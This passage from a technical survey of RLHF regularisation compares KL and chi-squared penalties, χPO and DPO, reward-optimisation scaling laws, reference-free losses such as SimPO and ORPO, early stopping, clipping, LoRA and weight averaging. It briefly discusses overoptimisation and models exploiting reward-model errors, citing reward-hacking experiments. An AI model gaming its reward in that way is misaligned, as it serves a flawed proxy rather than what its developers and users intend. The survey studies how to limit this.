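Huang and colleagues call the second term bias. The penalty counts against a good policy for its distance from the reference even when the estimated reward is accurate. They call the third term overoptimisation error. Like variance, it comes from noise in the estimate, and it falls with more data or a stronger penalty. The noise lowers the average reward because maximisation favours responses whose rewards the model has overestimated. This error is distinct from the variance of the policy's reward across datasets. Reducing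 that variance would not raise the average, because expected reward is linear in the policy.

The guarantee also differs from the James–Stein guarantee, which is that the shrunken estimate improves on the raw one. Huang and colleagues' theorem compares the trained policy with every policy that the data cover well. The reference policy has a coverage coefficient of 1, so the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference.

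The theorem is more useful for its rate than for choosing $\beta$. Its leading term contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, which is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, under which raters almost always agree when two responses differ greatly in reward, so their choices carry little information about the exact size of the difference. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C(\bar\pi)$, which is unknown. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ without knowing $C(\bar\pi)$ gives a somewhat worse bound, proportional to $C(\bar\pi)/\sqrt n$. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies built from a reward model, one value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate against all comparison policies at once, but they don't know how to find it from the data.

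The $1/\sqrt n$ rule differs from the Bayesian version of Example A, where $\beta$ should fall as $1/n$, because that example fixed the reward gap at 1. With a gap of $g$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, the Bayesian value of $\beta$ is $s^2/(2g)$. A worst-case guarantee has to allow for gaps about as small as $s$, where the Bayesian value is proportional to $s$, and so to $1/\sqrt n$. The worst-case rule of Kitagawa and colleagues, which sets $\beta$ to 0.41 standard errors, falls at the same rate.

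### The case against KL

A KL penalty can allow much larger departures from the reference model than a chi-squared penalty of the same strength $\beta$. If rewards have range $R$, training with a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while the limit with a chi-squared penalty is of order $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

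Huang and colleagues' practical method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), combines a KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, so the derivation of DPO still works. The only substantial change to the DPO loss is replacing $\log \rho$ with $\rho + \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. For large $\rho$, the sum grows much faster than the logarithm alone, so the policy needs a much smaller increase in probability to account for the same preference.

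To compare χPO with DPO, they construct a problem with one prompt and four responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

In a dataset of $n$ comparisons between responses sampled from the reference, neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears about 13% of the time. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. No method could reliably find $a_1$ from such data, but a sensible one should still do about as well as always giving $a_0$, which earns 0.5 and has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

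With $n = 1{,}000$ and the mistaken reward, the exact solutions for the two penalties earn the following true rewards.

| β | KL penalty (DPO) | Combined penalty (χPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Under the KL penalty, the bad response $a_2$ becomes more likely than $a_0$ once $\beta$ falls below $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.07 here. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO cuts the probability of $a_0$ from 0.50 to 0.04, even though $a_0$ is the better of the two responses in the data. Huang and colleagues connect this to a known problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses during training.

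DPO with $\beta$ near 0.15 loses only 0.03 in this small problem, so Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to rule out every $\beta$. In that construction, values above $1/(2\log n)$ cause too much bias. This threshold falls slowly, from 0.07 with a thousand comparisons to 0.04 with a million. With the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO's error shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's. This is a worst-case result with ties broken in favour of the wrong reward, so it does not show that DPO usually fails.

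They also trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far less sensitive to a small $\beta$ and to long training. But the same $\beta$ means a stronger pull in χPO, which adds a second penalty to the first, so comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ favours it. At the best setting for each, the difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard errors, which were 1.3 and 2.1 points.

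A different change to the training procedure can also produce pessimism. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study reinforcement learning on responses from an older, fixed policy. Their guarantee requires all-policy coverage when training uses a KL penalty and the baseline is the average penalised reward for each prompt. Lowering the baseline by a small constant weakens the requirement to single-policy coverage, because it has the same effect as adding some supervised training on the older policy's responses. The amount subtracted should shrink as $1/\sqrt n$.

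For their guarantee, Cao and colleagues assume that the set of available policies contains every geometric mixture of its members. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with added supervised training can fail without this kind of convexity condition, which they consider unrealistic for language models.

### The number of comparisons and the divergence budget

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of data can support with any learning method. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. The learner sees $M$ comparisons and may then choose a policy within a divergence budget of $K$ nats. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues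 prove that the average gain over it is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the budget, a standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity under a new distribution by the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the quantity's average exponential under the old one. Applied to the reward multiplied by some $t > 0$, it gives

$$\text{gain} \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

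The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With a budget of 8 nats, the gain is therefore at most four standard deviations, however good the data are.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ independent normal draws, which on average is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. If $p = 1$, this limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000.

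Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to these limits. It contains a comparison of every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives their ranking. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{M})\}}$, within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the upper bound. The same rate holds when raters' random errors follow the Bradley–Terry model.

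They recommend letting the budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons then raises the recommended budget by only 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 raises the budget by 6.2. The model explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. Its ideal proxy is the average reward given all the data, and a policy that optimises this proxy never does worse with a larger budget. The declines in quality seen in measured curves depend on errors that such a proxy doesn't have.

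This logarithmic rule and the rule setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ both let the policy move away from the reference only logarithmically as data accumulate, although they apply to different penalties and lower $\beta$ at very different rates. When rewards under the reference are normal, a tilted policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the reference has $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons lowers $\beta$ from $0.28\sigma$ to $0.20\sigma$ under the logarithmic rule, whereas the $1/\sqrt n$ rule would divide it by 22. But the $1/\sqrt n$ rule applies to the chi-squared penalty, which keeps the probability ratio below roughly $1 + R/\beta$. The KL divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio, so under this rule it grows at most like $\tfrac12 \log n$.

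Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and they trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed model. They then chose the response with the highest proxy reward among $N$ candidates, calculated the average gold reward of the chosen responses for various $N$, and recorded the highest average.

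This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the fit had an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. A fit to $\sqrt M$ was much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. The pattern also held when the sampled responses were reweighted to imitate a tilted policy, and when a third of the labels were flipped at random.

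There is strong evidence that gains grow about as slowly as $\log M$, but weaker evidence that they follow $\sqrt{\log M}$ exactly. Over the tested range, the two are almost linear functions of each other. For the smallest proxy, they fitted about equally well, with $\log M$ slightly ahead on noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better.

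The experiment also differs from the theory in how $M$ grows. Each prompt had 300 comparisons and larger datasets had more prompts, so the gains depended on how well the proxy generalised between prompts. The theory represents this generalisation with $p$, which the experiment does not measure. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8.0 nats, while $\log 300{,}000$ is 12.6. Taken literally, the formula predicts a plateau within the tested range unless $p$ is about 0.01 or less.

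Aouad and colleagues used only preferences generated by a model and did not train any policies. They also used the gold reward to find the best $N$, which a developer could not do. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the advice about $K$ only indirectly.

### Fast rates on the penalised objective

Some results suggest that a KL penalty makes learning much faster in contextual bandits, where a learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward, similar to a language model answering a single prompt. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to come within $\Delta$ of the optimum grows like $1/\Delta$ instead of the usual $1/\Delta^2$. Equivalently, the shortfall after $n$ samples shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

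These results measure how far a policy falls short of the best value of the penalised objective. The opening section showed that this shortfall is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for a policy $\pi$, where $\pi^*$ is the tilted policy for the true reward. An error $e$ in the reward shifts the log-odds by $e/\beta$, and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small shifts. The shortfall is therefore about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, with the variance taken over responses from $\pi^*$. Since this variance falls as $1/n$, the shortfall falls as $1/(\beta n)$.

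Suppose that two responses are equally likely under the reference, their true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 1$. Overestimating or underestimating this difference by 0.1 changes the expected true reward by 0.02 and lowers the penalised objective by 0.001. An error of 0.01 changes the expected true reward by 0.002 and lowers the penalised objective by 0.00001. Reducing the error tenfold therefore makes the change in true reward ten times smaller and the loss in the penalised objective a hundred times smaller.

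*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives a rate of $1/n$ on the penalised objective and $1/\sqrt n$ on true reward. Even the second rate describes the gap between the trained policy and the tilted policy for the true reward, so it leaves out the bias that the penalty introduces. In Example C from the previous section, the tilted policy after 1,000 votes is almost optimal on the penalised objective, but it gives the better response only 40% of the time, so its expected true reward is 0.6 below the best possible.

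The fast rate also disappears when the penalty is weak. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that any method needs a number of samples of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\Delta},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

in the worst case, multiplied by a coverage coefficient and a measure of the reward model's complexity. For $\beta < \Delta$, this is the usual slow rate. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar change when a learner chooses repeatedly among $A$ options for $T$ rounds. The total shortfall grows logarithmically with $T$ if $\beta$ is above about $\sqrt{A/T}$, and like $\sqrt{AT}$ if it is below. A $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the best choice in Huang and colleagues' bound, turns $1/(\beta n)$ back into $1/\sqrt n$.

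In these results, the learner still needs pessimism in addition to the KL penalty. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the first $1/n$ rate assumed that the reference covered all policies uniformly. Later methods add pessimism and reach the same rate with single-policy coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast rate to a penalty on KL(reference || policy). In the simplest version of its method, the learner first subtracts from each estimated reward the same kind of allowance that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, then applies the penalty.

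### Errors that more data do not remove

More prompts and responses reduce the sampling error in estimating a policy's penalised objective, but Tang and colleagues identify a bias that remains even with unlimited data. It comes from clipping the log ratio between the policy and the reference to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, which developers often do to stabilise training. Clipping makes the estimated penalty less noisy by limiting the influence of rare, extreme responses, but it also changes the objective by up to $\beta$ times the average amount removed.

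Choosing $\tau$ is therefore another trade-off between bias and variance. With $n$ prompts, $m$ responses to each and a confidence level of $1 - \delta$, the bound is tightest when the fraction of responses that exceed the limit is

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nm}}\right).$$

With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 4.4% of responses for 10,000 prompts and 0.44% for a million, because there is less noise to suppress in the larger sample. Tang and colleagues call the version that sets $\tau$ from the same sample a heuristic, since their theorem assumes a fixed limit.

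A wrong reward model is a larger problem. The bound with the chi-squared penalty uses only the size of the error $\varepsilon$, so it holds for systematic errors as well as random ones. Suppose that

$$\varepsilon^2 = b^2 + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $v/n$ is sampling error and $b$ is the error that would remain with unlimited comparisons, perhaps because the reward model can't represent what raters care about. As $n$ grows, the best $\beta$ falls toward $b/(2\sqrt{C(\bar\pi)})$ instead of zero. With $b = 0.01$ and $C(\bar\pi) = 4$, it stops falling at 0.0025, and the bound never drops below 0.04. A schedule that keeps reducing $\beta$ as $1/\sqrt n$ would eventually make the bound worse, because $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ would start to rise again. The guarantees from Huang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the available policies include the best one under their penalty, which for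 their method is equivalent to assuming that the reward model can represent the true reward. Rewards with heavy-tailed errors fall outside these results too, because the theorems assume bounded or normal rewards.

Developers can't estimate $b$ from the preference data alone. Collecting comparisons on the new policy's own responses can reduce the error from poor coverage, because $C(\pi)$ then measures distance from more relevant data. But the "true reward" in theorems based on Bradley–Terry comparisons is whatever explains the raters' choices. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, collecting more of their comparisons will only make the estimate of that preference more precise.

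## Methods without a reference model, and what still holds them near the start

The guarantees discussed so far apply to objectives that contain a reference policy, but many current methods leave it out. Some use a loss on preference data that depends only on the policy's own probabilities, and others use reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0$. The resulting models often still stay fairly close to their starting point because other features of the training procedure anchor them.

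### Preference losses that use only the policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score each response by its average log probability per token. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{b}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{b}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $b$ is a scale and $\gamma$ is a margin. In their experiments, values of $b$ between 2 and 2.5 and of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

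SimPO drops the reference model mainly because DPO's training loss doesn't match how the policy generates text. The loss depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference, but generation uses only the policy's own probabilities. Among the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implied reward, it gave the preferred response a lower average log probability than the rejected one in almost half.

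Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −0.8. Any narrowing of this gap brings the DPO loss below $\log 2$. With $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO loss stays above $\log 2$ until the preferred response leads by 0.5 per token, a total change of 0.7. SimPO therefore moves the policy furthest on pairs where the starting model gives the rejected response the higher average.

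SimPO also cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Because the preference data are fixed, a DPO user can instead compute the reference model's log probabilities once and store them. The reference model then takes up no memory during training, but this saves time only if training makes several passes through the data.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, drop the separate supervised stage as well. They had fine-tuned a small model on preferred dialogue responses alone and found that the probability of the rejected responses rose too. Their loss therefore adds a mild penalty on rejected responses to ordinary supervised training. With $p(y)$ for the exponential of the average log probability per token, it is

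$$-\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right).$$

They used values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. The first term is a kind of anchor, but it pulls the model toward the preferred responses in the data, which may come from quite different models.

With ORPO, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, compared with 50.6% after supervised training and DPO. But the DPO baselines in that paper were weak, and one, built on Llama 2, produced output that the benchmark could not score. Meng and colleagues started every method from the same checkpoint and tuned each one. The next table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with answers of its own. IPO is a variant of DPO with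 a squared loss.

| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO in all four settings, while ORPO never beat DPO. The table doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the reference model, because SimPO also handles length differently and adds a margin. On the Mistral base model, SimPO's score fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin, and to 11.9%, below DPO's score, without the division by length. Without that division, the model wrote long, repetitive text.

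### Reinforcement learning with β = 0

Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves only the expected reward. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes from 2025 for training reasoning models, both do this on tasks where a program checks the answers. DAPO argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so penalizing that movement makes little sense.

Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that later recipes for agents also omit the penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. When Lambert and co-workers tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

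Saving memory is another reason to drop the reference model. Conventional RLHF with PPO keeps four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. If a program computes the reward and the algorithm needs no value network, the reference is the only network left besides the policy.

The shrinkage argument is also weaker when a program scores responses by comparing final answers. Such a program is about as accurate on unusual responses as on common ones, although a model may still find ways to exploit its errors. With much less noise in the reward, there is less reason to accept the bias that a penalty introduces.

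Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, varied $\beta$ while training small models on mathematics problems and found that lower values gave higher accuracy and more stable training. However, many of their runs used a sharpened reference, made by raising the base model's probabilities to a power and renormalising. A strong pull toward that reference moves the policy away from its starting point, so the result is weaker evidence about an ordinary KL penalty. The paper also cites several large-scale recipes that keep the KL term.

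### Leaving out the reference as choosing a uniform one

If the reference in DPO gives every response the same probability, it cancels from the loss, which becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

For two responses of equal length $L$, this is the SimPO loss with $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = b/L$. With $b = 2$ and responses of 200 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.01.

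Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, reach the same loss from an objective that adds $\beta$ times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. The two routes agree because, with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a fixed length $L$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = L \log V - \text{entropy}(\pi).$$

The division by length and the margin do not follow from this derivation. Çağatan and Akgün treat them as practical additions.

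Leaving out the reference model changes the shrinkage target from fluent text to a uniform distribution, which consists almost entirely of random strings. Suppose the reference gives a fluent answer a log probability of −60 and a meaningless one of the same length −500, and the reward model mistakenly scores the meaningless one higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the mistake shifts the log-odds by 20 nats toward the meaningless answer. Under the KL penalty to the reference, the fluent answer still leads by 420 nats. With a uniform reference, the meaningless answer becomes almost 500 million times as likely as the fluent one. In Example B, switching to a uniform reference also removed nearly all of the benefit.

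SimPO models don't write random strings, because training starts from a fluent model and the loss involves only the responses in the dataset. That protection is lost when the policy generates its own training responses. A KL penalty on those responses grows as the policy moves away from the reference, but an entropy bonus grows as the responses become less probable, so nothing keeps the policy near the reference. Çağatan and Akgün kept the rest of the training pipeline unchanged and found that the KL divergence between successive policies kept increasing only in the runs that used the entropy bonus.

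They also suggest that the margin in SimPO partly replaces the reference. The DPO loss contains the term $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$, which acts as a margin that varies between pairs. During DPO training of a one-billion-parameter model, the log ratio in this term stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant might have much the same effect. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the differences between pairs.

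Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, use a reference-free loss to train a small agent to imitate a larger one that receives extra information from the surrounding software. One part of the loss teaches the small agent to prefer the action the large one takes with this information over the action it takes without it. By itself, this part would rank actions only by the ratio of their probabilities with and without the information, so an action whose probability rises from 0.1% to 2% would rank above one that rises from 60% to 90%. A second part, which trains on the large agent's full responses, teaches the small agent which actions are common.

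In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) deliberately move their ideal policy closer to giving all responses equal probability as their trust in the reward model falls. Their training algorithm adjusts only responses that the model has generated, so random strings should rarely enter the calculation.

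### A reference that does not hold the policy

A reference in the loss is no guarantee of an anchor either. Let $h = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$ be the change in log-odds between two responses relative to the reference. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$. If every rater prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so its optimum gives the rejected response zero probability for every positive $\beta$. Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the squared loss

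$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the penalty strength. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) traces the difference to the transformation of the preference probability. DPO in effect uses the log-odds, which are infinite for a unanimous preference, whereas IPO uses the probability itself.

If a share $q$ of raters prefers A to B, the best $h$ is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ for DPO and $(2q-1)/(2\tau)$ for IPO. The next table shows the resulting probability of A when the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5.

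| Share preferring A | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

With $\beta = 10$, DPO barely moves the policy when 99% of raters agree, but the reference no longer constrains the policy at all when every rater agrees. Preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so every such pair is unanimous in the data, even if a larger group of raters would have split. Penalised reinforcement learning avoids the problem as long as the estimated rewards are finite, because the tilted policy then gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce.

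The DPO loss also doesn't specify where the probability taken from the rejected response goes. If the preferred response is four times as probable as the rejected one, taking a little probability from the rejected response lowers the loss four times as much as adding the same amount to the preferred one. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) similarly concludes from the gradients that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. According to *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), the optimum can give very high probability to tokens that never appear as preferred in the data.

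In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, IPO scored below DPO in all four settings. In practice, training stops long before DPO reaches its degenerate optimum, which may be why avoiding that optimum gave IPO no advantage there.

In a more extreme case, Mittal and colleagues used the base model's own log probability as the reward, with $\beta = 0$. The optimal policy always gives the single most probable response, so it can be far from the base model's distribution. The most probable responses also tend to be very short. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.5% at its best checkpoint and 19.6% at the end of training. With a reward for correct answers and no penalty, the same model scored 66.8% at its best checkpoint and 66.9% at the end.

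### Early stopping and small learning rates

Stopping early is closely related to a ridge penalty toward the starting weights. Take the quadratic approximation used earlier for the $L^2$-SP penalty, where the loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, its minimum is at $w_i^*$ and training starts from $w_i^0$. After gradient descent with very small steps,

$$w_i(t) = (1 - e^{-\lambda_i t})\, w_i^* + e^{-\lambda_i t}\, w_i^0,$$

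where $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. This is a shrinkage estimator with $c = e^{-\lambda_i t}$. The penalty with strength $\alpha = 1/t$ has $c = 1/(1 + \lambda_i t)$ instead. For $t = 1$, early stopping keeps 9.5% of the departure from the starting weights in a direction with curvature 0.1, and the penalty keeps 9.1%. With curvature 9, they keep 99.99% and 90%.

For linear regression, a comparison of their risks takes only a few lines. Let $u = \lambda_i t$. The earlier formula for the risk of a shrinkage estimator holds in each direction. Since $e^{-u} \leq 1/(1+u)$, early stopping never has the larger bias. Its variance is larger by a factor of

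$$\left(\frac{(1 - e^{-u})(1+u)}{u}\right)^2,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1.69 near $u = 1.8$. The risk of early stopping is therefore never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with $\alpha = 1/t$, whatever the true weights are. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani published this result in 2019.

Halving the learning rate has the same effect on $t$ as halving the number of steps, so a small learning rate is the same kind of anchor. The match with a ridge penalty is looser for language models, because their optimisers usually rescale the step for each weight and because an estimated reward has no finite optimum for the weights to approach. Like a fixed ridge penalty, stopping at a fixed time has no James–Stein guarantee.

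Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed reasonably close to the reference model without a penalty for moving away from it. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to learn from new data without losing existing knowledge. They also warn that training could in principle lower the SimPO loss while the model degenerates.

Experiments by Çağatan and Akgün show that the learning rate can be an unreliable anchor. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using an entropy bonus and no reference model. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three soon overoptimised the reward. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus was not what kept it stable. The middle model failed even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, although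 it trained well at $10^{-6}$ with a KL penalty. They ran each setting only once, so some of the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

### Clipped updates

PPO limits each update by comparing the new policy with the one that generated the current batch of responses. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the objective stops rewarding further change in the same direction. The comparison policy is updated with each batch, so this limit does not pull the policy back toward the starting model.

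An idealised version makes the difference exact. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after $k$ updates, and let each update maximise the expected reward minus $\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$. By the formula for the tilted policy, each update multiplies every probability by $e^{r/\kappa}$ and renormalises. After $k$ updates from the reference,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)/\kappa},$$

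which is the tilted policy with $\beta = \kappa/k$. In the three-response example from the opening section, one update with $\kappa = 5$ gives response C a probability of 0.08, and ten updates give it 0.89. Limiting the steps only slows the policy down, and the number of steps determines how far it goes. This fits the finding from experiments on reward hacking that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping.

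Çağatan and Akgün tested whether tighter clipping could replace the reference model. They reduced the allowed change to as little as 0.01% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it still drifted faster and faster until it overoptimised.

Recent work on agents has nonetheless put more effort into this kind of limit, according to Lambert. Agents may take more than twenty turns on a task, and the software that generates their responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains them. In TMax, training became less stable beyond ten turns, but runs with fewer than five turns did not have this problem. Some newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training policies. These methods address errors from training on data that no longer match the policy, but they do not limit how far the policy moves from its starting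 point overall.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a constant and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product has a low rank, such as 8. In terms of shrinkage, this is closer to a constraint than to a penalty. It limits the rank of the change to $W$ but not its size.

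In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used PPO to train 0.2% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used other language models to judge how often its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 37.0% |
| All parameters, clamped KL penalty | 46.7% |
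| LoRA, clamped KL penalty | 47.5% |
| LoRA, ordinary KL penalty | 46.7% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% |
| LoRA, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% |

The clamped version sets a token's estimated penalty to zero when it would be negative, and the Jensen–Shannon penalty compares both models with their average. Removing the penalty did no harm, and Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA was already keeping the model close to its starting point. They could not test this because they lacked the hardware to train all the parameters without a penalty. Their penalty was also weak, with $\beta = 0.02$, and most runs levelled off after about 100 steps. Training all the parameters might have worked just as well without a penalty in such a short run.

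### Averaging with the starting weights

Once training is over, a developer can still pull the model back by averaging its weights with those of the starting model:

$$w_c = (1-c)\, w + c\, w^0.$$

This is linear shrinkage with a single $c$, as in the *DisTaC* experiments on vision tasks.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used averaging to reduce forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on something new. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless and measured its ability to answer common-sense questions, understand texts and translate from French. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse. They compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes in the weights, LoRA and a penalty on changes in the outputs. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. At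 almost any level of reward, averaging caused the least forgetting.

In a separate test with PPO, averaging also gave a much better trade-off than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. This is surprising given the earlier algebra. For small changes, the log probabilities are roughly linear in the weights, so averaging the weights roughly averages the log probabilities. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, averaging the log probabilities is the same as raising $\beta$ to $\beta/(1-c)$. Averaging halfway would then double the penalty, and the two methods would give the same trade-off.

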